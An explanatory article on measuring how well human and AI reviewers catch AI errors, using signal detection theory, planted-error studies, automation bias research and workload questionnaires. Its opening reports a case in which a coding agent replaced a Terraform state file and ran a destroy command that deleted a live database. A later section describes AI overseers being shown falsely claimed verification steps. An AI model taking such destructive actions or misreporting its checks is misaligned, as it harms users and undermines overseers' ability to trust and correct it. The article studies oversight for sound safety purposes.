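# Measuring the effectiveness of human oversight of AI outputs

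## What human oversight of AI outputs is and what it means for it to work

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor the system and can intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Radiologists oversee software that reads scans, programmers oversee software that writes and runs code, and remote operators oversee driverless vehicles. Legislators and AI developers rely on these people as a safeguard, sometimes the last one before an error does damage. How often this safeguard works is an empirical question whose answer depends on what counts as working.

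*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 that shows the parts of human oversight. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform, was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service. He used Claude Code, an Anthropic AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's behalf. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, thought it made no sense and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

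Grigorev told the agent to find and delete the duplicates while he fetched the old files. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. The plan looked logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform's network, its automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

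Grigorev was acting as a supervisor, a person who watches one or more AI agents at work and can stop or redirect them. A reviewer judges single outputs before or after they take effect, as a radiologist does when checking the AI reading of a scan. Within about an hour, Grigorev caught one flawed step and let another through. He had the same skills and the same power to stop the agent both times, but he knew more about one step than the other.

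### A definition and three aims

In 2025 a group of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl to work out what effective oversight would be. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of that meeting, gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot something odd doesn't count, and an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. The same person may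 still both use and oversee a system, as when a radiologist uses an AI tool to reach a diagnosis and also corrects the tool's mistakes.

Monitoring and intervening are separate activities. Monitoring means observing behaviour and outputs against some benchmark, a task that psychologists analyse with signal detection theory. Intervening means correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or retraining the system. Either can fail on its own, because a person may not notice a problem or may have no means to stop it.

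Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of human oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides flawed outputs and leaves sound ones alone, well enough that the human and AI together do better than either would alone.

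Success at a lower aim is weak evidence of success at a higher one. A driver who takes the wheel when an alarm sounds has not shown that he would notice a fault without the alarm. A reviewer who catches most flawed outputs may still do more harm than good by overriding sound ones. Before things went wrong that evening, Grigorev overruled the agent's sound recommendation to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He did this to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and it left both projects in one Terraform setup.

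### Who checks, and when

Lawyers often distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves an output, and a human on the loop, who monitors a process and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, an account of the Dagstuhl meeting by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records this distinction. It is roughly the difference between a reviewer and a supervisor. A reviewer is usually given the output and one question to answer about it, while a supervisor has to notice when the process needs attention and may be doing other work at the time.

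One Dagstuhl working group considered a remote supervisor of a driverless fleet who does not watch the vehicles continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to the supervisor but make time-critical decisions themselves. The supervisor can therefore catch an error only if the vehicle has detected a problem. If a vehicle misjudges a scene without detecting one, the supervisor receives no request.

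*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are domain experts, with the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from those who are oversight experts, trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist using a diagnostic tool is a domain expert, while an engineer who monitors the tool for malfunctions is closer to an oversight expert and may be unable to read a scan.

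The timing of oversight limits what it can achieve. Review before an action can prevent harm, while review afterwards can limit the damage or prevent the next case. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy over time. Later review can cover every output or only a sample, and it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, but it comes too late for a patient whom a doctor has already treated based on a wrong reading.

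After losing his database, Grigorev began checking the agent's work earlier. The agent now produces a plan, and he reads it before running the commands himself. This takes longer, which is why many programmers don't do it. Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code lets users decide how often the agent must ask permission, and that some prefer to let it act on its own.

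### From flawed output to avoided harm

For oversight to avert harm in a particular case, the flawed output must reach a person, who must notice it or a sign that something is wrong, judge it to be flawed, and act in time. The action must then prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions that closely match these steps. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the person is able to act and that a workable intervention exists. Across Grigorev's two decisions, the failure occurred at the second step, noticing the problem.

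| Link | Rebuilding the infrastructure | Running "terraform destroy" |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed output reaches a person | The list of new resources appeared on his screen | The agent announced the command |
| The person notices | He saw that the list was far too long | He missed the exchange of the state files, the one sign that the command was dangerous |
| The person judges it flawed | He knew that the infrastructure already existed | The command looked logical |
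| The person acts in time | He cancelled, after the agent had created some duplicates | He did nothing |
| Harm is avoided | In part: the duplicates needed clearing up | No: the live platform was gone |

The probability that oversight averts the harm from a flawed output is the product of the probabilities that each link in the chain holds, given that the earlier links have held. If p₁ is the probability that the output reaches a person, p₂ the probability that the person then notices the flaw, and so on, the product is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. With an illustrative value of 0.9 for each link, the product is about 0.59, so oversight fails to avert the harm from about four in ten flawed outputs.

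A measurement of one link therefore gives an upper bound for the whole chain. If an experimenter hands participants every flawed output, p₁ is 1 by design, and if participants only have to tick a box marked "wrong", the last two links go untested. The outcome alone can also mislead. Grigorev got his data back because Amazon held a hidden copy, not because of his supervision, so someone who checked only whether the data survived would have counted his oversight as a success.

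### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.

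A factory worker lacks causal power if he sees a robot swing towards a colleague and the stop button he presses is out of order. Grigorev could have halted the agent with a keystroke, but he lacked epistemic access because he did not know what the command would delete. Oversight fails for lack of self-control, without anyone neglecting a duty, if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. To illustrate bad intentions, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the outcome worse. Intentions can also fall short without malice, as when a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let through an output that he knows is wrong.

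An overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. An organisation that withholds power or knowledge from its reviewers therefore cannot fairly hold them responsible for errors they fail to catch or correct.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves a gap for measurement. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, and how effective oversight must be remains an open question. Some of the conditions can be checked before anything goes wrong, for example by pressing the stop button to see whether the robot halts. Epistemic access is harder to check, since a reviewer with every relevant document on the screen may still miss what matters.

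### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the automation did not point out. It removes epistemic access even when the facts are visible. In *Automation*, an early study for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on six others. The gauges were always right, and the students with the aid knew this.

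Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. They did this despite underestimating the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94.

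Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. But a student who followed every announcement and ignored everything else would have scored 88. The students therefore added almost nothing to what the aid would have achieved alone, though they had all the information needed to correct it.

Laboratory studies of students are weak evidence about professionals. But Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias in several kinds of decisions assisted by newer AI tools, including medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, interface and accountability.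 Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it is the only psychological bias named in the European Union's AI Act.

### Ground truth, and why a reviewer's presence proves little

Skitka could count these errors because the gauges provided ground truth, an independent record of which outputs were right. Without ground truth, an approval may mean that the reviewer examined a sound output and rightly passed it, or that the reviewer approved a flawed one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, but paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. The approval rate alone could not have shown how often reviewers miss dangerous commands. Planting errors is one way to obtain ground truth, because the experimenter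 knows which outputs are flawed.

For the same reason, the presence of a reviewer doesn't measure whether oversight works. It shows that a flawed output could reach a person, which is at most the first link in the chain. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well people had performed, and the experimenters knew the true performance. Adding the human monitor made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the results less accurate. The monitors did not step in most often on the worst estimates, as an effective safeguard would. They adjusted 64 per cent of the estimates with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those with large ones, and when they did adjust, they corrected the large errors by less.

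Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight structures can create an illusion of control and let organisations blame the overseer for failures. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so heavily that they essentially stopped reviewing code. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a staff list would not reveal the problem. The Dagstuhl participants proposed several measures that bear on whether oversight could work, including documentation and the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental load. They also proposed measuring the AI system's performance with and without oversight, which would show what difference the overseer makes.

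How much of this evidence an organisation needs depends on what it wants to claim. The most demanding setting is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) reduces a safety case to a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim.

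A safety case might claim that human reviewers will stop an agent's dangerous commands, using a record of their training as evidence and arguing that trained people recognise danger. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step in the case. For example, reviewers may approve by habit after the fiftieth request, and the training record does not rule this out. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion "paper safety". A case that offered the reviewers' names and qualifications as proof that they catch errors would be an example.

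## Catch rates, false alarms and the errors that remain

A reviewer can err by accepting a flawed output or by flagging a sound one. Counting only the first kind of error gives a perfect score to a reviewer who flags everything. Measuring whether reviewers can tell flawed outputs from sound ones therefore requires counting both.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to measure oversight. Psychologists developed the theory to study the limits of the senses, for example by asking listeners whether a burst of noise contained a tone. In oversight, the reviewer tries to detect the AI system's errors instead of a tone. Each output is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either flags or accepts it, which gives four possible outcomes.

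| | Reviewer flags the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. In the theory used to explain these rates, every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Flawed outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some sound outputs look suspicious. In the standard model, these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for flawed ones, and the reviewer flags any output that looks worse than a threshold.

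Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c that the reviewer flags readily. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound curve at 0 and the threshold at t. A share F of the sound curve lies above the threshold, so t = −z(F). The flawed curve has its centre at d′ and a share H above the same threshold, so d′ − t = z(H). Substituting for t gives the first formula, and subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, from t gives the second.

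### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) describe an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They recruited 12 experts with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. The experts first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

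The researchers planted errors in some of the AI scores by moving them at least two points, making them too generous or too harsh. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They discarded eight of the 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 AI scores within one point of the ground truth.

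If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, sensitivity d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, and criterion c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72. The experts could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent, but they needed fairly strong evidence before they objected. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, they would have caught about 71 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the correct scores.

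The experts seldom revised their own ratings when they doubted the AI's score. They changed 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. An expert who had already scored the video and then rejected the AI's score had good reason to keep her own, so the low revision rate is less worrying than it sounds. Of the ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, 17 per cent moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of the 312 ratings where the AI score was a planted error.

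But nobody in this experiment had to correct the AI's score or stop it from taking effect, so the 44 per cent measures only noticing and judging a flaw, not intervening.

### Sharper or merely more suspicious

Many evaluations report accuracy, the share of all outputs that the reviewer judges correctly. If b is the base rate of flawed outputs, accuracy equals bH + (1 − b)(1 − F). Very different reviewers can have the same accuracy. Suppose half of all outputs are flawed. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones has an accuracy of 80 per cent, as does one who catches 99 per cent and wrongly flags 39 per cent. The second reviewer is better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones (a d′ of 2.6, against 1.7) and much more inclined to flag (a criterion of −1.0, against a neutral 0).

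The rates of 99 and 39 per cent come from an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) in which the overseers were AI models, not people. Five language models oversaw an AI assistant that recommended restaurants. In each of 19 tasks, a user listed several requirements, and the assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that broke exactly one. The overseer could always see the customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied the procedural trace, a written account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. The longest version included a claim that the assistant had double-checked the requirement at issue. This claim was false when the recommendation was flawed.

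| Trace shown to the overseer | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of verification | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With detailed traces, the overseers still caught almost every error but rejected far more correct recommendations. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this from a decline in their ability to recognise errors, which requires a different remedy. An overseer that cannot recognise errors needs more ability or better information, while one that rejects too much needs a different threshold.

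The values of d′ in this table are less reliable than the false alarm rates. A catch rate of exactly 100 per cent would make z infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to extreme rates, and d′ then depends partly on that correction. The errors were also easy to find, so the results don't show whether a persuasive trace could hide a subtle error.

Part of the shift occurred because the customer reviews in the trials above did not name the restaurant they described. The overseers' stated reason for rejecting was the missing name in about 60 per cent of the false alarms. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated this reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Even with labels, false alarms rose with the detail of the trace in three of the five models, while the other two, both Claude Opus models from Anthropic, barely changed. In the worst affected model,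 Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, confidence was almost the same for wrong rejections as for correct acceptances, so it could not have served as a warning.

A change of interface can also shift people's thresholds, and so alter which kinds of mistakes they make, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold. The task was to detect a theme, not a flawed output, so the result does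 not show that recommendations make reviewers more ready to flag errors.

The catch rate alone is no more reliable than accuracy. If it falls over a shift, the reviewer may have lost sensitivity or become more reluctant to flag. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that the false alarm rate distinguishes the two, because it rises when sensitivity falls and drops when the reviewer becomes more reluctant. If false alarms were already rare, the rate cannot drop much further, and the two explanations cannot be told apart.

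### What remains among 1,000 outputs

An organisation usually cares less about d′ than about how many errors get past its reviewers. To work that out, it needs the base rate as well as H and F. Suppose reviewers with the rates from the teaching-video experiment check 1,000 outputs, 5 per cent of them flawed.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
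| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The reviewers accept 883 outputs, and 28 of these are flawed, so the remaining error rate is 28/883, or about 3.2 per cent. In general it is

b(1 − H) / [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)].

Review reduced the error rate from 5 to 3.2 per cent but produced 95 false alarms. Fewer than one in five flags identified a real error. The reviewers' accuracy was 87.7 per cent, lower than the 95 per cent they would have scored by approving everything without looking.

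This projection assumes that the experts would behave the same way when flaws are rarer. In the experiment, about a quarter of the scores in the comparison were planted errors, and changing how common targets are can shift people's criteria for flagging them. If reviewers who seldom see flaws become more reluctant to flag, they will catch fewer than 22 and raise fewer false alarms. A catch rate from a test with many planted errors is therefore an unreliable guide to the catch rate in work where errors are rare.

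Organisations often have no ground truth and record only how many outputs their reviewers approve or override. The approval rate is 1 − bH − (1 − b)F, a single number that depends on three unknowns. The following reviewers all approve 88.3 per cent of outputs.

| Reviewer | Base rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flawed outputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 11.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
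| Has the experts' rates | 5% | 44% | 10% | 28 |
| Flags at random | 5% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 44 |

A rise in the override rate does not show that reviewers have become more careful either, since the AI system may have got worse. Knowing the base rate would narrow the possibilities, but the reviewer who flags at random and the one with the experts' rates would still have the same override rate. To tell them apart, someone has to determine which outputs in a sample are correct, and the sample has to include accepted outputs.

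### When review does more harm than good

Whether 95 false alarms are a fair price for 22 catches depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of accepting a flawed output and A the cost of a false alarm, such as an hour of rework or the loss of a correct diagnosis. Without review, the expected cost per output is bM, because every flawed output goes through. With review it is b(1 − H)M + (1 − b)FA. Review lowers the cost only if

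bHM > (1 − b)FA, or equivalently M/A > (1 − b)F / (bH).

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the right-hand side is 95/22, or about 4.3. If a missed flaw costs less than 4.3 times as much as a false alarm, the organisation would do better to accept every output without review. This calculation favours review because it assumes that every catch leads to a successful correction and that reviewers' time is free. Adding a cost per output for their time raises the threshold above 4.3.

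The same reasoning sets the best criterion. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the standard approach, which weights the payoff of each of the four outcomes by its probability and chooses the threshold with the highest expected value. A reviewer should flag an output when the expected cost of accepting it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it. With two bell curves of equal width, this puts the best criterion at

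c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − b)A / (bM)].

When flawed outputs become rarer, (1 − b)/b grows and the best criterion rises. The table shows the effect on a reviewer with a d′ of 1.13 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The second column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for reviewers to break even if they keep the experts' catch rate of 44 per cent and false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

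| Base rate | Break-even M/A at 44% and 10% | Best criterion | Catch rate at best criterion | False alarm rate at best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 | −1.68 | 99% | 87% |
| 5% | 4.3 | −0.05 | 73% | 30% |
| 1% | 22.5 | 1.41 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 227 | 3.46 | 0.2% | 0.003% |

When one output in a hundred is flawed, this reviewer's best strategy lets four out of five flaws through. Being stricter would catch more of them, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra catches would prevent. With the same base rate and the same weighting of misses and false alarms, a better reviewer with a d′ of 3 would, at the best criterion, catch 83 per cent of flaws and wrongly flag about 2 per cent of sound outputs. As AI systems become more reliable, then, telling reviewers to be more vigilant achieves less, and review is worth having only if reviewers can really tell flawed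 outputs from sound ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. A tendency to accept advice improves the outcome when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make it worse when the person is more accurate. But people may not find the best threshold unaided. Lynn and colleagues note that participants in detection experiments do not easily adapt their threshold to the payoffs the experimenter sets.

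Campaigns against automation bias can overcorrect. A warning that the AI may be wrong could lower reviewers' criterion for overriding it without raising their sensitivity, so they would override more sound outputs as well as more flawed ones. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law may give AI providers an incentive to design for overcorrection, while the organisations that use the systems and the people whose cases those organisations decide suffer the consequences.

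The base rate can also reverse a conclusion about AI overseers. Showing an overseer a detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4 per cent to none but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with half of all recommendations flawed, the trace is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5 per cent of recommendations were flawed, the same rates would raise that threshold to about 285 times.

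### How far to trust a measured catch rate

A catch rate is an estimate from a limited number of flawed outputs. If a reviewer catches 11 of 25 planted errors, the observed rate is 44 per cent, but the 95 per cent binomial confidence interval runs from about 24 to 65 per cent. For larger samples, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/n],

where n is the number of flawed outputs. Pinning down a catch rate of 44 per cent to within ten points either way takes about 95 flawed outputs, and getting within five points takes about 380. Sound outputs do nothing to narrow this interval. At a base rate of 1 per cent, an organisation that relied on naturally occurring errors would have to establish the truth about some 38,000 outputs to find 380 flawed ones. Planted errors are a shortcut, and airports use it when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

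The approximation fails when a reviewer misses nothing, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it when no one in a clinical trial has a given side effect.

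A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors may thus miss up to 10 per cent of such errors. To support a claim that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent, an organisation needs them to catch all of about 300 planted errors. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the search was before taking comfort from a count of zero. Anyone testing reviewers with planted errors should likewise check how hard the errors were to spot. A test with 300 crude errors can only put a bound on how often reviewers miss errors of that kind.

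### Where the model strains

The experts in the teaching-video experiment caught 29 per cent of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, these figures correspond to d′ values of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. The overall catch rate of 44 per cent is an average over the errors the researchers planted, and a different mix would have produced a different rate. An organisation could raise its reviewers' measured catch rate by planting more obvious flaws. Reporting results by type and size of error guards against this, though each group then contains fewer errors and has a wider interval.

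Sorting outputs into flawed and sound also discards information about how wrong they are, because a score that is two points off counts the same as one that is four points off. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, let an event be a signal to some degree and a response be partial, so a single judgment can count partly as a hit and partly as a false alarm. This suits outputs such as reports, which may contain anything from a clumsy phrase to a dangerous mistake, but someone still has to decide how serious each flaw is.

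The binomial interval assumes independent trials, but reviewers' judgments are rarely independent. The 44 per cent comes from 312 judgments, which would give an interval of roughly 39 to 50 per cent if they were independent. But the same 12 people judged each of only 26 errors, and if one expert misses an error, others probably will too. If judgments of the same error had a correlation of 0.2, an illustrative value, the 312 would carry about as much information as 98 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 34 to 54 per cent. Dong and colleagues allowed for this kind of dependence by resampling whole videos when they calculated their intervals.

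A reviewer's threshold, or criterion, may also drift. The basic theory treats it as fixed, but *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) points to mounting evidence that observers adjust it as they go. A single value of c for a day's work may therefore be an average of cautious and permissive periods.

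All these calculations also depend on agreement about which outputs are flawed. In the teaching-video experiment, one researcher decided the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The experts' blind ratings agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The main result was that a randomly chosen planted error had a 77 per cent chance of receiving lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score. This figure hardly changed when the researchers used the experts' blind ratings as the ground truth instead.

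Expert consensus can also be wrong. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the experts' consensus had been used as the ground truth, the AI's valid criticism would have counted as an error, and an expert who rejected it would have been credited with catching a mistake.

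Disagreement about whether an output is unfair may concern values as well as facts. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfairness, but an investigator must first choose a standard of fairness to determine what counts as a hit or a false alarm. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses their example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. The software's provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's (0.30/0.40), so the shortlist is unfair by this standard, and a reviewer who flags it scores a hit.

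The reviewer's employer might still consider the process fair, and a court applying European non-discrimination law would look at the context as well as the statistics. A study described in EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) used another standard, which defines a fair system as one trained without protected characteristics such as gender and nationality. If the hiring software met that standard, flagging the same shortlist would be a false alarm. The choice of standard also determines what a reviewer needs to see. Nobody can detect a breach of the 80 per cent rule by looking at one application at a time, so a reviewer who could only do that would have a low catch rate however carefully she read.

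## Questionnaires and probes for workload, situation awareness and trust

Two reviewers can each miss half of all flawed outputs for different reasons. One may have only fifteen seconds per output, while the other has plenty of time but works from a screen that leaves out the evidence. Assigning fewer outputs would help the first reviewer but not the second, who needs a better screen. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have developed instruments, many of them for aviation, that could distinguish these cases. The main ones measure workload, situation awareness and trust.

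Questionnaires and probes for workload, situation awareness and trust do not measure whether a reviewer caught an error. In their account of the Dagstuhl meeting, Langer and colleagues list workload and situation awareness among the human factors that oversight depends on. But they propose measuring effectiveness by whether people detect and override erroneous outputs, whether people follow the oversight protocol, and how the system performs in the long run.

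### Workload: the NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most widely used workload questionnaire. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland define workload as the burden on a person of achieving a particular level of performance, so the same task can impose different workloads on two people. They collected ratings of ten possible components of workload in 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to flight simulations, and reduced the ten components to six scales.

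After a task, the person marks a point on a line for each scale, and the researcher converts the mark into a number up to 100. The person then picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. Here is an invented example for someone who has just checked a batch of AI-written code.

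| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, searching and remembering the task required | 75 | 4 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were (low is good, high is poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform at that level | 65 | 3 |
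| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 55 | 1 |

The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which gives 1,030/15, or about 69. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings, about 53. Most of the difference comes from physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk but counts for a sixth of the raw score. Comparing one study's raw scores with another's weighted scores would therefore be a mistake.

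Many researchers skip the weighting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some do so to save time and others because weighted and raw scores correlate highly in some studies. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two methods. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she concluded that "you can take your pick". Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, criticise the original weighting method. The method is rigid, because anyone whose 15 choices are consistent with one another gets the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale therefore always receives a third of the total weight and the bottom one none, even if the person thinks the scales are almost equally important.

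Hart and Staveland validated the questionnaire on six men who performed 13 tasks, including tracking a moving target, memorising items, rotating shapes in the mind and supervising a simulated process. Depending on the type of task, the six ratings together accounted for 78 to 90 per cent of the variation in the men's single overall rating of workload, which shows that one self-report agrees with another. In a separate study, people's ratings correlated at 0.83 with those they gave four weeks later. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist by experts at George Mason University, lists a test of validity in Hart's original 1986 publication, but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales have the structure claimed for them.

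The questionnaire needs little change for AI review. The six ratings take less than a minute, so a reviewer can complete them after each batch of outputs, while the experience is fresh. Hart and Staveland warn that people have no fixed standard of low or high workload and that ratings of very different tasks are not comparable. A sound study therefore starts by having all reviewers rate the same reference batch, then has each reviewer rate both conditions, such as checking 20 outputs an hour and checking 40. The performance scale can also serve as a measure of confidence. If a reviewer reports near-perfect success on a batch in which she missed half the errors, her confidence does not reliably indicate how many errors she catches.

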